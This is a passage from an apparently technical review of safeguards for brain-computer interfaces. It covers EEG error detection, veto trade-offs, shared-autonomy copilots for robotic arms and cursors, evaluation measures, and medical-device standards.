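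3. It computes the score w · x + b and reports an error if the score is above zero.

The weights w come from calibration trials in which the correct answer is known:

w = S⁻¹ (μ_error − μ_correct)

Here μ_error and μ_correct are the average lists for error trials and correct trials, and S describes how the 960 numbers vary together within each kind of trial. A number gets a large weight if its average differs clearly between the two kinds and it varies little within each kind.

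Each participant completed 600 calibration trials, which takes half an hour at three seconds per trial. That is still too few to estimate S reliably, and with fewer trials than numbers, S has no inverse. The team therefore used shrinkage, which replaces S with

(1 − λ) S + λD

where D keeps the variance of each number but drops the relations between them, and λ lies between 0 and 1.

Detection accuracy varies widely. Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed 13 laboratory studies of people working with robots and found average accuracies from 54% to 87.2%. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) reported 91% for seven people and a simulated robot, giving errors and correct actions equal weight. In Wang and colleagues' study, seven of 16 participants stayed below 70%, and the team left them out of the live test.

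### Most vetoes can hit correct commands

Suppose 10 of 100 commands are wrong. A detector catches 80% of the wrong ones but also flags 20% of the correct ones.

| | Vetoed | Carried out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong commands | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Correct commands | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The share of errors among executed commands falls from 10% to 2.7% (2 of 74). But only 8 of the 26 vetoes stop a misread command, and the other 18 cancel commands that the decoder had read correctly.

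With the penalties from the section on confidence (C for a wrong action and h for a halt), the total penalty is 10C without the detector and 2C + 26h with it. The detector is therefore worthwhile if C is more than 3.25 times h. For the full cup of tea (C = 20, h = 1), it reduces the total from 200 to 66.

A better decoder makes the same detector less useful. If only 2 of 100 commands are wrong, about 21 are vetoed, and on average only 1.6 of those vetoes stop an error. The detector is then worth using only if a wrong action is more than 13 times as bad as a halt.

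These figures also depend on the veto arriving before the movement. A person can't respond to an error they haven't perceived, so the system must either announce the command first or let the device start moving and then stop it.

### A robot arm that learns from disapproval

A system can use doubtful vetoes to improve later movements instead of acting on any single one. Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues (2021) did this with 13 able-bodied people and a robotic arm in *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*. In the first experiment, the arm moved past a wine glass, sometimes closer than the user liked. The user started each movement with a joystick and released the joystick to correct a path that looked risky.

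The team trained a decoder on EEG from around the moment of release. It then gave each path a weight:

weight = 1 − probability of an error response

A path with a 10% probability of an error response got a weight of 0.9, and one with 65% got 0.35. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what a person values from examples of behaviour, then built a map of preferred distances around the glass, giving more influence to paths with higher weights. The controller adjusted its next path to fit the map.

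With this method, one misread response does little damage. In one case, the user accepted three paths, but the decoder gave two similar ones weights of 0.91 and 0.81 and the third only 0.35. The new path still stayed close to the accepted ones.

In live use, error detection was 83% accurate when the software was given the half-second to examine and 70% accurate when it had to monitor the whole movement. The 70% is hard to interpret because about 85% of trials in the first experiment were correct. A detector that never reported an error would therefore score about 85% if every trial counted equally.

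The users' corrections fell sharply once the arm began to learn, after three or five example paths.

| Experiment | Corrections before learning | Corrections during learning |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a wine glass, 8 people | 60 of 224 (27%) | 9 of 336 (3%) |
| Moving objects among obstacles, 5 people | 41 of 192 (21%) | 24 of 320 (8%) |

In the first experiment, three examples worked as well as five. But the earlier paths came from random settings, so a controller that ignored the brain signal and averaged those settings might also have needed fewer corrections. The signal seems to have helped, because the learned settings were closer to those each user had accepted than to those they had corrected, and people with less accurate detectors made more corrections. A comparison with a controller that weighted all paths equally would have shown how much the signal helped.

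The detector could also have been responding to the movement of releasing the joystick. To check this, Batzianoulis and colleagues had people watch while someone else held the joystick. The response to unwanted paths did not differ significantly between watching and holding it.

### The veto as an uncertain clue

Wang and colleagues used the error response to guide a robot towards a target that only the user could see. The simulated robot moved one cell at a time on an 11-by-11 grid and could detect the target only in its own cell or the four next to it. If a step took it further from the target, the user's brain should produce an error response. The detector output 1 if it found an error response and 0 if it didn't.

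The team treated the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent makes a series of decisions from uncertain clues because it can't observe the full situation. A 70% accurate detector reports the opposite of the truth 30% of the time. The agent used a neural network with a memory, so it could combine several weak clues before changing direction. It also received its last move, the step number, a record of visited cells and whether the target was nearby.

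Training took far more attempts than a person could sit through, so the team used simulated error signals. The average number of steps to the target was:

| Signal | Open grid | Grid with obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 50.7 |
| 70% accurate | 34.8 | 40.8 |
| 80% accurate | 24.0 | 25.7 |

An agent has to learn how much to trust the signal. One trained with perfect signals needed about 40 steps when accuracy dropped to 70%, because it turned around at every false alarm. An agent trained with 75% accurate signals needed about 27. When signals were perfect, this second agent's caution added only about two steps.

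Seven people then guided the robot with live EEG, at 73% accuracy on the open grid and 69% among obstacles. On the open grid, the robot reached the target within 60 steps in 81.2% of runs, compared with 79.7% for simulated agents without a signal, a difference of about two of the 133 runs. Among obstacles, it did so in 85.0% of runs, compared with 69.4%, but the team never ran the agent without a signal on the same set of runs. The paper reports speed gains of 8% and 12% in the body but 14.9% in the abstract.

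### Where live detection now stands

Some recent work still uses the response mainly to train robots. For example, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) used detectors trained on recorded EEG to speed up learning for a robot arm with seven joints. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* (Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues, 2026) instead used detected errors to adjust a device while people were controlling it.

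In the live test, three participants with spinal cord injuries steered a cursor using electrodes in the motor cortex. A second decoder examined the same signals in 80-millisecond windows and estimated the probability that the cursor was moving away from its target. When that probability exceeded 85%, the software cut the cursor's speed to 30% of normal. If a cursor moves the wrong way at 10 cm per second for half a second, slowing it for the whole period reduces the error from 5 cm to 1.5 cm. At the same speed, a false alarm in one window reduces progress by about half a centimetre, so this design tolerates false alarms much better than one that cancels whole commands.

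Damping affected the three users differently. One, whose implant was nearly ten years old, improved on all six measures, including success rate and straightness of path. Another, who had the weakest signals, reached more targets but did not steer straighter. The third already reached almost all the targets without damping, but with it his path strayed less from the ideal line. All three found the task easier with damping. The detector also helped in two tasks it had not been trained on, dragging an object and holding a virtual cup still under an ice dispenser.

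The evidence comes from only four to seven sessions per person, and every session began without damping, so practice may have contributed. It is also uncertain whether the detector responds to the user's perception of an error. The brain signals contained less information about the intended direction during errors, and this drop began before the cursor strayed, so the detector may partly be recognising moments when the movement signal is poor. That would still be useful, but it would make the detector more like a confidence gate than a veto.

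EEG error detection has not reached the same stage with exoskeletons. Kumar and colleagues' participants controlled an exoskeleton live by motor imagery, but the team detected errors only afterwards, from recordings. A detector trained on other people's data gave a randomly chosen error a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct movement 77–78% of the time, where 50% is chance. The team had first removed 36% of the trials because of eye movements and other disturbances, which a working device would have to handle.

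Soriano-Segura and colleagues (2026) report better results from six healthy people in a walking exoskeleton. Their network caught 94% of unwanted stops and wrongly flagged 19% of wanted ones. At these rates, if 10 of every 100 commands were wrong, vetoing the flagged ones would leave errors in less than 1% of executed commands, but nearly two thirds of the vetoes would block correct commands. False alarm rates ranged from 0% to 39% across participants.

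A more serious weakness of the test is that the unwanted stops came while participants were relaxing, and the wanted ones while they were imagining a stop. The network could therefore have learned to tell relaxation from motor imagery without detecting errors. It also did worse when the team removed frequencies above 10 cycles a second, which include much of the motor imagery signal. Separating the two explanations would require wanted and unwanted stops during the same mental task.

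### Late, missing and ambiguous vetoes

In Batzianoulis and colleagues' live test, the detector recognised an error an average of 0.76 seconds after the user released the joystick, so releasing the joystick is a faster stop signal for anyone who can do it. During that delay, an arm moving at 20 cm per second would travel about 15 cm, far enough to knock over a cup.

Announcing an action before carrying it out can give the user time to veto it. Soriano-Segura and colleagues' wristbands vibrated for two seconds before the exoskeleton stopped. Their detector needed 1.5 seconds of EEG and less than 0.2 seconds of processing, which would leave about 0.3 seconds to cancel the stop. They have not yet tested cancelling a stop live.

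However, the announcement has to surprise the user. Kumar and colleagues found no clear error response when participants failed to start the right command. They suggest that participants expected the failure because a bar on the screen showed the decoder's output moving the wrong way. Wang and colleagues found that the response shrank over the first four wrong moves in a row. A user who has come to expect mistakes may therefore produce weaker vetoes when they are most needed. Many experiments avoid this problem by limiting errors to 20–35% of trials, but a weak EEG decoder makes errors more often than that.

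The veto also shares the decoder's weaknesses, since a loose electrode or a tired user can affect both at once. Suppose that on a bad day 30% of commands are wrong and the detector catches only 40% of them, with false alarms still at 20%. Errors among executed commands fall only from 30% to 24%. Studies reviewed by Achanccaray and colleagues found that mental workload and boredom weaken the error response. Yasuhara and Nambu (2025), in *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control*, asked people to balance a ball on a board while trying to steer a cursor by motor imagery. The response did not change significantly with difficulty, but a detector trained without the balancing task became less accurate when balancing was hard.

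A correct veto rules out one command but may not identify the one the user wanted. Rejecting "left" leaves three possibilities if there are four commands, but only one if there are two. The robot in *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (2017) chose between two objects and switched to the other when it detected an error response. With the detector from the table above, switching would correct 8 wrong commands but spoil 18 right ones, raising errors from 10 to 20 per 100. Automatic switching with this detector reduces errors only if more than 20% of the original commands are wrong. Otherwise it is better to pause and ask the user, or to slow down as Gontier and colleagues' cursor did.

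### Asking first, or giving the user a stop signal

Asking the user to confirm each command before the movement starts avoids most of these problems. Suppose the user answers "yes" or "no" through a decoder that is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the first decoder's. If 90 of 100 commands were decoded correctly, 81 of those and 1 of the 10 wrong ones get through, compared with 72 and 2 for the error detector. However, the user has to give an extra answer for every command, including the 90 that were already correct.

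Whether confirming commands takes longer overall than waiting for an error response depends on how long the original command takes. In Tang and colleagues' wheelchair, a selection takes about seven seconds and a jaw-clench confirmation about three. If the decoder is right 90% of the time and the jaw signal never fails, each correct command takes 11.1 seconds on average (10/0.9). Replacing the confirmation with a one-second wait for an error response gives the same average (8/0.72), because false alarms force the user to repeat commands. If the decoder needed only one second per command, the error response would be faster, averaging 2.8 seconds against 4.4 for confirmation.

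Confirmation therefore suits slow, important choices. The 2026 review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a system for choosing a vehicle's destination that was 98.9% accurate but took 26 seconds per choice. That delay is acceptable once per journey, but not for steering. When mistakes are easy to undo, correcting them afterwards takes less effort than confirming everything. Card and colleagues describe how the man with the speech implant can correct his sentences on a screen, using his gaze or an implant-controlled cursor.

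A separate stop signal requires effort only when something goes wrong. In the example with 10 errors per 100 commands, the user would clench the jaw 10 times instead of 100. A muscle signal can also specify the correction. Achanccaray and colleagues describe a robot that chose targets for drilling while a person supervised it. An error response or a hand gesture could reveal a mistake, and a gesture to the left or right then selected the proper target. The robot reached the correct target 97.3% of the time. Error responses were detected with only about 54% accuracy in a test of two people, so the gestures probably contributed more to that result.

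Muscle and eye signals also cause false alarms. People clench their jaws when they eat, and they look away from a robotic arm when someone speaks to them. The designer can require a distinctive pattern, such as two clenches in quick succession, but this delays the stop. The user must also remain able to give the signal as their condition changes. Someone with advancing ALS may lose control of the jaw and later of the eyes, so the stop signal needs regular testing and a replacement before it fails.

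## Judging a safeguard by the errors it stops and the control it leaves the user

A copilot can raise the success rate in a test by interpreting the user's signals better or by relying on them less. Suppose a user asks a robotic arm for a cup 90 times and a book 10 times, through a decoder that is right 90% of the time for either object. Copilot A fetches whatever the decoder outputs, while Copilot B always fetches the cup.

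| | Copilot A | Copilot B |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90% | 90% |
| Time per object | 20 s | 15 s |
| Cup requests fulfilled | 81 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Book requests fulfilled | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Correct commands overruled | 0 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| Success if a coin toss replaces the decoder | 50% | 90% |

B's user decides when the arm moves but not what it fetches. The last row shows this, as the signal swap does in the NI-ACT study. A paper that published only the first two rows would make B look better.

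### What a fair test reports

At least six measures are needed to compare safeguards.

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Harmful errors | Spills, collisions and other damage, per 100 intended actions and per hour of rest |
| Harmless errors | Wrong movements that the user can undo, per 100 intended actions |
| False activations | Movements per hour of rest |
| Coverage | Share of intended actions that start, as intended, within a set time |
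| Time to finish | Time from the first attempt to the end of the task, with failures counted at the time limit |
| Wrongful overrides | Share of correctly decoded commands that the copilot blocks or replaces |

Combining these measures into one score hides the trade-offs between them, as GUARDIAN's safety rate did. Coverage should count only correct commands, which is a stricter definition than the one used for NeuroCommitSSM.

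Wrongful overrides are the hardest to count because researchers have to know what the user wanted. They can tell the user which object to request, or ask afterwards. They should also count wrongful overrides separately for each command. Copilot B overrules only 10% of correct commands overall, but every correct request for the book.

Measuring the rate of false activations requires long periods of rest. If false activations occur at random at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rate × T), which drops below 5% when the rate times T exceeds 3. An hour without a false activation therefore rules out only rates above three per hour. The live test in *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* had ten rest periods of ten seconds per run. One run without a false activation would rule out only rates above 108 per hour,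 so researchers would need to combine many runs to rule out much lower rates.

### Two decoders with the same accuracy

Decoder accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures. Repeated readings help only if different goals produce different patterns of output, and Kim and colleagues turned this idea into a formula in *Beyond Accuracy*. For two goals i and j, they compare the corresponding rows of the confusion matrix C:

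Γ_ij = −ln [ min over s of Σ C_im^(1−s) × C_jm^s ]

The sum runs over the decoder's possible outputs m, and s lies between 0 and 1. This quantity, the Chernoff information, is zero if both goals produce the same mix of outputs, and it grows as the mixes become more different. After t readings, the chance of confusing the two goals is at most e^(−t × Γ_ij). Adding up these limits over all readings and pairs gives

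U = (1/K) × Σ 1 / (e^(Γ_ij) − 1)

where K is the number of goals and the sum covers every ordered pair of different goals. U limits how many times, on average, the copilot's best guess can be wrong, however long the trial lasts.

Two hypothetical decoders, X and Y, each recognise four commands: left hand, right hand, feet and tongue. Decoder X always recognises the feet and tongue, but it outputs "left" and "right" equally often for either hand, so its accuracy is 75%. Decoder Y is right 50% of the time for every command and spreads its errors evenly. For Y, Γ is 0.094 for every pair and U is about 31, so the copilot's best guess is wrong at most about 31 times on average, even in a trial with 600 readings. For X, Γ is zero for the two hands. If all four goals are equally common, half the trials involve a hand, and the copilot is wrong half the time in those. Averaged over all trials, that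 is 150 wrong guesses per 600 readings, and the total grows with the length of the trial.

The paper measures regret, which is how much worse the robot does than one that knows the goal. Its main result is that total regret stays below a fixed limit if every pair of goals is distinguishable. If even one pair is not, regret grows in proportion to the length of the trial, whatever the accuracy.

The proof assumes that the user's goal stays fixed, that the confusion matrix is known and stable, and that readings are independent of each other and of the robot's movements. It also assumes that the copilot always heads for the most probable goal and that the penalty for heading for a wrong one lies between fixed limits. Real BCIs violate several of these assumptions, since windows overlap, signals drift and users react to what they see. Correlated readings contain less new information, and if every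 reading repeated the first, more readings would not help at all. The copilot can therefore be wrong more often than U allows. Kim and colleagues write that correlated readings make their bounds conservative, which is incorrect for U.

The most striking example comes from one person's recorded EEG. Two decoders each got 20 of 57 validation trials right (35.1%), but U was 99 for the first and 171 for the second. On new recordings, the second decoder's regret was 9.6 times the first's. However, the decoders' accuracies on those recordings were 48.3% and 34.7%, so a second accuracy test would also have identified the worse decoder.

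Across 17 image classifiers, the logarithm of U explained 89% of the variation in regret, compared with 70% for accuracy, and across 130 tests with four kinds of body sensor, it explained 76%, compared with 66%. But when the decoders all used the same kind of EEG features, U identified the one with higher regret in only 56% of pairs with matching accuracy, which is close to chance. U is therefore more useful for choosing between sensors, such as EEG and muscle electrodes, than between similar EEG decoders. These regret figures all come from a simulated reaching task, so they don't show how a live user would fare.

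### Recorded signals and live users

A replay test can feed the same recorded signals through several safeguards, so any difference in the results comes from the safeguards. It is also safe and cheap. But a recorded user can't correct a mistake, get tired, adapt to the device or lose trust in it.

These omissions can bias the result in either direction. A replay test may make a safeguard look worse than it is, because a live user who sees the arm heading for the wrong cup can send another command. It may also make a safeguard look better than it is, because a user who has repeated a command five times may produce a weaker signal on the sixth attempt. A user may also stop using the arm if it spills tea on them on the first day.

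Few people have implants, but a simulated implant allows live tests with many more users. Alcolea, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Less is more*, used one to compare four decoders in tests with 48 able-bodied people. Each person wore a glove that measured their finger movements, and a neural network turned these into the activity of 45 to 82 simulated neurons. One of the decoders then used that activity to move a cursor in real time.

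The most successful decoder allowed only nine commands: stop, and slow or fast movement in each of four directions. It blended them slightly to smooth the changes between commands. Users hit 93% of targets with it, compared with 26–56% for three decoders that allowed any speed and direction. A monkey with a real implant succeeded 61% of the time with the nine-command decoder and 37% with a continuous one. Limiting the commands made the cursor less jittery and gave users an explicit way to stop.

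The gap between recorded and live results is often large, according to the review *Comprehensive evaluation methods for translating BCI into practical applications*, but *Real-Time Navigation in Google Street View® Using a Motor Imagery-Based BCI* found no significant difference between offline and live accuracy for telling the left hand from the right (p = 0.91). Individual results varied more in live use (35% to 100%) than offline (42% to 85%). The live system may therefore fail for some users even when the average in a replay test is good.

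Users also learn. In *The Cybathlon BCI race*, Perdikis, Tonin and colleagues (2018) trained two people with severe paralysis from spinal cord injury to control a character in a racing game by motor imagery. The team gave equal weight to learning by the user, the decoder and the application, and credits this approach for the pair's competition results. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech BCIs, argues that the best decoder may be the one people can learn to control steadily and with little effort, even if another is more accurate offline.

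Few live tests have included disabled users. Padfield and colleagues note that researchers often test devices intended for disabled people, such as brain-controlled wheelchairs, only on healthy participants. The studies that did include people with paralysis found large benefits. The copilots in Pittsburgh and at UCLA let users do some tasks they could not do without help, and slowing the cursor after detected errors made control easier for all three of Gontier and colleagues' participants. But these groups were tiny, and most of the tests lasted only a few sessions, so they can't show how a user's own control changes over months with a copilot.

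### The Slow-Fast argument

That long-term change is the concern of Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Nagarajan warns of "neuroadaptive overfitting", in which an assistant adapts to quick signs of success, such as shorter times or less effort, at the expense of what the user wants in the long run. In symbols:

ΔP > 0 while ΔG < 0

P is short-term performance, and G is an outcome that the user or a clinician chose in advance, such as the user's sense of control. The term applies only if the assistance changes with repeated use, so a copilot that always dominates, with α fixed at 0.9, is ordinary over-assistance.

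Suppose a copilot raises its share of control, α, whenever this shortens a task. Over a month, α rises from 0.3 to 0.8, and success with the copilot on rises from 70% to 90%. The user puts less effort into each imagined movement because the arm reaches its target anyway. The decoder is retrained on these weaker signals and becomes less accurate. Success with the copilot off falls from 40% to 25%, but tests run only with the copilot on would not show this decline.

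Nagarajan presents no new data, so this sequence remains a hypothesis. The closest evidence concerns users and decoders that adapt to each other without a copilot. In an experiment by Madduri and colleagues with muscle signals, the decoder's learning rate and the limits on its settings affected both performance and the user's behaviour. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, accepts this finding but argues that the experiment can't isolate how the user adapts, because the user and decoder respond to each other and different ways of learning could produce the same joint behaviour. If a copilot also adapted, separating the adaptation of user, decoder and copilot would be even harder.

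Nagarajan proposes a supervisory program that chooses between three modes based on the strength of the signal, the uncertainty, the stakes, the user's fatigue and the user's goals. The arm would assist at once if the signal were clear and the cup empty. If the signal were unclear, it might limit its movement or show the user several options. If hot tea were near the user's face, it would ask for confirmation, decline to act or return control. The program combines several safeguards from earlier sections, but Nagarajan offers it as a framework to test, not as a finished algorithm. Returning control would be a poor choice for someone who can't steer the arm without help.

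The proposed tests are useful even if the warning is exaggerated. Researchers could keep the decoded signals the same and change only the assistance, which would separate the copilot's effect from the decoder's errors. They could also reduce the assistance from time to time and measure what users can still do. The second test needs live users over weeks or months.

Many users want help that works. For someone who needs a drink, a stronger brain signal has little value in itself. Nagarajan accepts that some users may prefer speed or autonomy to fine control. In rehabilitation, however, a stroke patient who is relearning to move may need the effort that a copilot would remove.

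Assistance can strengthen the sense of agency, the feeling of causing and controlling what happens. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* describes studies in which people controlled a system with unpredictable delays or other disturbances. They felt more agency when assistance improved their performance, even when they knew about the assistance. The effect may not occur when people already feel firmly in control without it. A noisy EEG decoder resembles these disturbed systems, so good assistance may increase its user's sense of control.

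The amount of help matters too. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* reviews an experiment in which a computer helped people move a mouse pointer to a target. The researchers inferred people's sense of agency from their tendency to perceive their own action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. This tendency remained with mild assistance but weakened significantly with medium and high assistance.

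### Performance against the sense of control

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, tested the trade-off between assistance and control with 24 people who steered a robotic arm by joystick. The software blended each user's direction with an autonomous agent's, setting the agent's weight, α, to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Higher values shortened the arm's path but lowered users' sense of agency, as measured by a questionnaire. Agency and path length had a correlation of 0.52, which indicates a clear but far from complete trade-off. In some trials, the arm took a nearly ideal path while the user's agency score stayed above neutral.

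Participants could then set α themselves with a dial. α averaged about 0.5 in 54% of trials, about 1 in 20%, and 0 in 5%. The dial started at 0.5, and participants left it unchanged throughout two thirds of trials, so these figures may partly reflect the starting value or the effort of turning the dial.

Collier and colleagues suggest monitoring agency through the angle between the user's command and the arm's movement. If the user steers left and the agent steers forward at the same speed, the angle is 23 degrees at α = 0.3 and 67 degrees at α = 0.7. Larger angles tended to accompany lower agency scores. This measure can mislead with a BCI because the software has only the decoded command. When a copilot corrects a misread command, the angle is large even though the arm is doing what the user wants.

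Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues compared three levels of autonomy in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026). Fifteen pairs of healthy people used live EEG to control two robots in a simulated kitchen. Each pair had ten minutes to get the right food and drink to both people.

With assisted teleoperation, users drove the robot and selected objects with their gaze, then chose between two actions by motor imagery. With shared autonomy, they chose a destination and the robot drove there by itself. With full automation, they chose only a meal and a drink by motor imagery. At every level, clenching the jaw cancelled the decoded choice and selected the alternative.

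| Level | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Delivered a wrong item | Time spent giving commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted teleoperation | 2 of 15 | 10 | 3 | 250 s |
| Shared autonomy | 12 of 15 | 1 | 2 | 143 s |
| Full automation | 10 of 15 | 0 | 5 | 17 s |

The wrong-item column follows from the other results because the paper defines only two types of failure, timeouts and wrong items. More autonomy eliminated timeouts, but full automation delivered the most wrong items. The success rate alone doesn't show this change in the type of error.

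The EEG decoder was 59% accurate in offline tests, where chance is 50%. Full automation required four correct choices per pair, so EEG alone would have got all four right about 12% of the time (0.59⁴). The jaw decoder was 96% accurate. If users had always tried to correct mistakes, each final choice would have been right about 96% of the time, and all four about 85% of the time. The observed 67% therefore probably depended more on the jaw signal than on the EEG.

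Full automation caused significantly less workload than the other two levels, and users rated it the easiest to use and generally preferred it. Agency tended to be higher with shared autonomy than with full automation, but neither this difference (p = 0.065) nor the difference in success between the two levels was statistically significant. Douglas and colleagues point out that users selected objects by gaze under shared autonomy but by EEG under full automation. The study therefore doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy.

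*Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* reports that the arm hit an obstacle in 34% of trials under manual control with gaze and brain signals. When software shared control of both direction and speed, every trial succeeded.

*Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026) tested copilots for a robot that steers a guidewire through blood vessels. More autonomy did not consistently improve performance or acceptance, even with skilled users. Clinicians couldn't anticipate what the copilot would do, and it sometimes pushed the wire forward before they had finished rotating it. Of the modes in which AI moved the wire, they gave the best overall ranking to the one that let them delegate parts of the task.

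Showing the user what the agent has inferred may solve part of this problem. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), 25 people steered a robot arm by joystick in a shelving task and a sorting task. In both tasks, 88% preferred a version of shared autonomy that revealed the agent's inference through images or sound. The rest preferred either direct control (4% in shelving, 8% in sorting) or shared autonomy without feedback (8% in shelving, 4% in sorting). The preferred amount of detail differed between tasks, which suggests that the display should be adjustable.

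People with disabilities don't all want the same amount of help either. Collier and colleagues describe an earlier three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries who used a robotic arm. Full autonomy took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end of the study was higher with manual control.

Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, tested a feeding robot with ten people who had limited arm movement. They used voice commands, touchscreens and switches, with no brain signals. In the low-autonomy version, the user chose how the fork picked up the food, when it approached and how it entered the mouth. The other versions automated one of these steps. The ratings did not differ significantly between versions. (Collier and colleagues cite the study as showing that people tended to prefer more control, but it found only a trend.)

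Participants with more severe impairments gave the robot higher ratings. One wanted to give a single command and have "the robot decide everything else" except its speed. Another, who owned a similar arm without autonomy, said he took about 45 minutes to pick up one piece of fruit with it and bring it to his mouth, while trials in the study averaged a minute and a half. For him, even the low-autonomy robot offered much more independence than direct control.

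On average, participants would accept errors in picking up food about 30% of the time and errors in bringing it to the mouth 25% of the time. None noticed when the robot waited an extra five seconds before approaching. A test that counted the delay as equal to the other two errors would not match these users' priorities.

### What regulators and standards ask

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Manufacturers must identify hazards, reduce the risks and check that their protective measures work. They must also check whether these measures create new risks. For example, an automatic stop could leave a wheelchair in the middle of a road. The standard sets no universal limit on acceptable risk, so manufacturers must define their own criteria.

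In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration published guidance on implanted BCIs for people with paralysis or amputation, with nonbinding recommendations for laboratory tests and clinical studies. The guidance doesn't cover EEG headsets, because they aren't implanted.
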